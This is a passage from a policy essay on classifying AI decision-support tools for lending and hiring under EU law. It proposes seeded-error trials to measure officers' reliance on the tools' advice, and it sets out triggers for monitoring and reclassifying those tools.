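A provider that accepted the high-stakes class would not have to measure anything. Suppose the class costs a provider €200,000 a year and a trial costs €50,000. Counting only the first year's savings, the trial is worth running if its chance of success is above 25%. Providers who know that their users accept the tool's advice without checking it would mostly not run a trial, so regulators would have fewer hopeless claims to examine.

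To rebut the presumption, the loan ranker's provider would have to show that fewer than 10% of its errors change a decision for the worse. A trial could work like this:

- The tester recruits ordinary loan officers from several banks and gives them their usual software and their usual number of files per hour.
- The tester seeds 400 files with wrong recommendations, modelled on the tool's known failures. These include missing credit limits and misjudged gig workers as well as obvious slips.
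- The seeded files are mixed with 3,600 files that carry right recommendations. This keeps errors at the tool's real rate of 10%, because people notice errors more easily when they are common.
- Other officers decide the same 400 files without any recommendation, to show how many mistakes officers make by themselves.

Suppose officers decide 52 of the 400 seeded files wrongly with the bad advice (13%) and 32 wrongly without it (8%). The advice changed about 5% of the decisions for the worse, with a margin of error of roughly four percentage points. The upper end of that range is below 10%, so the provider passes narrowly. With only 100 seeded files in each group, the margin would be more than eight points and the result would be inconclusive. The true margin is somewhat wider than calculated because decisions by the same officer tend to be similar, so the tester should spread the files over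 many officers.

If officers also reject the advice in many of the 3,600 files with correct recommendations, they may be resisting all advice because they know they are in a trial. In that case, the tester shouldn't expect them to behave the same way at work.

At six minutes per file, the 4,400 decisions would take 440 hours. If an hour costs €50, that is €22,000, excluding the cost of paying the tester and writing the files. A large software company could easily afford this, but a start-up might not. Regulators could reduce the cost by publishing standard sets of seeded files, although developers would then design their tools around those files.

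The other tools need different seeds. For the summariser, the tester would omit an important fact from the summary but leave it in the file, then see whether the decision changed. For the shortlisting tool, the tester would add strong invented applications to those the software rejects. If nobody opens the rejected applications, the provider already knows that nobody would find the invented ones and doesn't need to hold a trial.

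### Monitoring and reclassification

After release, users would have to supply most of the evidence. A bank could continue to plant a few wrong recommendations and hide the score on a random sample of files. It could also log what reviewers considered as well as what they decided, as the ICO's toolkit recommends. According to Slaughter and May's *New ICO guidance on ADM*, the ICO's draft guidance says that reviewers should understand a system's logic, limitations and risks, and that ad hoc spot checks are not sufficient. By that standard, a bank couldn't keep an exemption by having its officers study an occasional file.

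The law should state in advance what leads to a new assessment. Reasonable triggers would be:

- seeded files show that more errors are changing decisions than the exemption allows;
- the developer retrains or replaces the model;
- officers spend much less time on each file than they did in the trial;
- customers start using the output for a different kind of decision;
- the agreement rate rises sharply.

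A rise in agreement should lead only to another test, because the tool may have become more accurate. There is a precedent for treating such a rise as a warning. Data Protection Report's *ICO blog post on AI and solely automated decision-making* (2019) describes the ICO's view that a firm's monitoring should flag reviewers who routinely agree with an AI system and can't show that they genuinely assessed its output. These reviewers' decisions could count as solely automated under the GDPR. Firms could use seeded files to tell careless agreement from justified agreement.

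One bad result shouldn't be enough to change the class. If 9% of a tool's errors changed decisions, a trial with 400 seeded files in each group would still give an estimate above 10% about one time in three. A regulator could require a second test before raising the class and a complete new trial before lowering it again, so that the class didn't change with every round of monitoring.

### Purpose first, then evidence of reliance

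A classification system can also combine purpose and reliance. A tool's purpose would set its class, but the tool could be exempt if there were evidence that users rely on it little.

The AI Act already has this structure, but its exemption depends on the tool's intended role. Laux and Ruschemeier think this leaves a gap in protection. People may still overrely on a system meant only to support a decision, yet no authority reviews the provider's claim to the exemption before release. The Act also sets no standard for what the person making the decision must do.

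Basing the exemption on measured rather than intended influence would make it stricter for some tools and more generous for others. A supposedly preparatory tool would lose the exemption if users let it settle their decisions. An admissions score could qualify if a trial showed that it had almost no effect on decisions. Exempting the score would require an amendment, because the Act never exempts a system that profiles people.

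| Tool | Purpose alone | Reliance and stakes | Hybrid |
|---|---|---|---|
| Loan ranker | High | High with heavy reliance | High unless a trial shows light reliance |
| Shortlisting tool | High | High unless someone reads enough of the rejected applications | High unless someone reads enough of the rejected applications |
| Deposit ranking | Not high | Not high, unless rare bank failures count | Not high |
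| General document summariser | Not high | High with heavy reliance | Not high |

The hybrid fails on the summariser because it uses evidence of reliance only to remove tools from the high class. It needs a second rule for tools that start outside that class. If a bank's officers regularly use a summariser when they decide on loans, this rule could require the bank to test how much they depend on it. Heavy reliance would then move the tool into the high class for that use. The bank should have the first duties, since the summariser's developer may not know how its customers use it.

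A summariser sold for assessing loan applications is different because its purpose could place it in the high class from the start. Under the Commission's draft, software that labels material "useful" or "less useful" does more than a narrow procedural task. Leaving a fact out of a summary involves a similar judgement, so the provider would have trouble claiming the exemption for narrow procedural tasks.

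With both rules, the hybrid looks better than either purpose or reliance alone. Purpose would determine the class of most tools before release and with little effort, and a provider that did nothing would still know its tool's class. Regulators would need evidence of reliance only where classifying by purpose would likely misclassify a tool.

The rule that exempts tools needs stronger evidence than the rule that brings them in. If a trial overstates reliance, a company pays for duties it didn't need, but if it understates reliance, applicants lose protection and may never find out. There is little evidence on how well loan officers' behaviour in a trial predicts their behaviour under a normal workload. Lawmakers could therefore introduce the rule that brings tools in first, and allow exemptions for tools like the loan ranker only once trials have been shown to predict everyday behaviour well.
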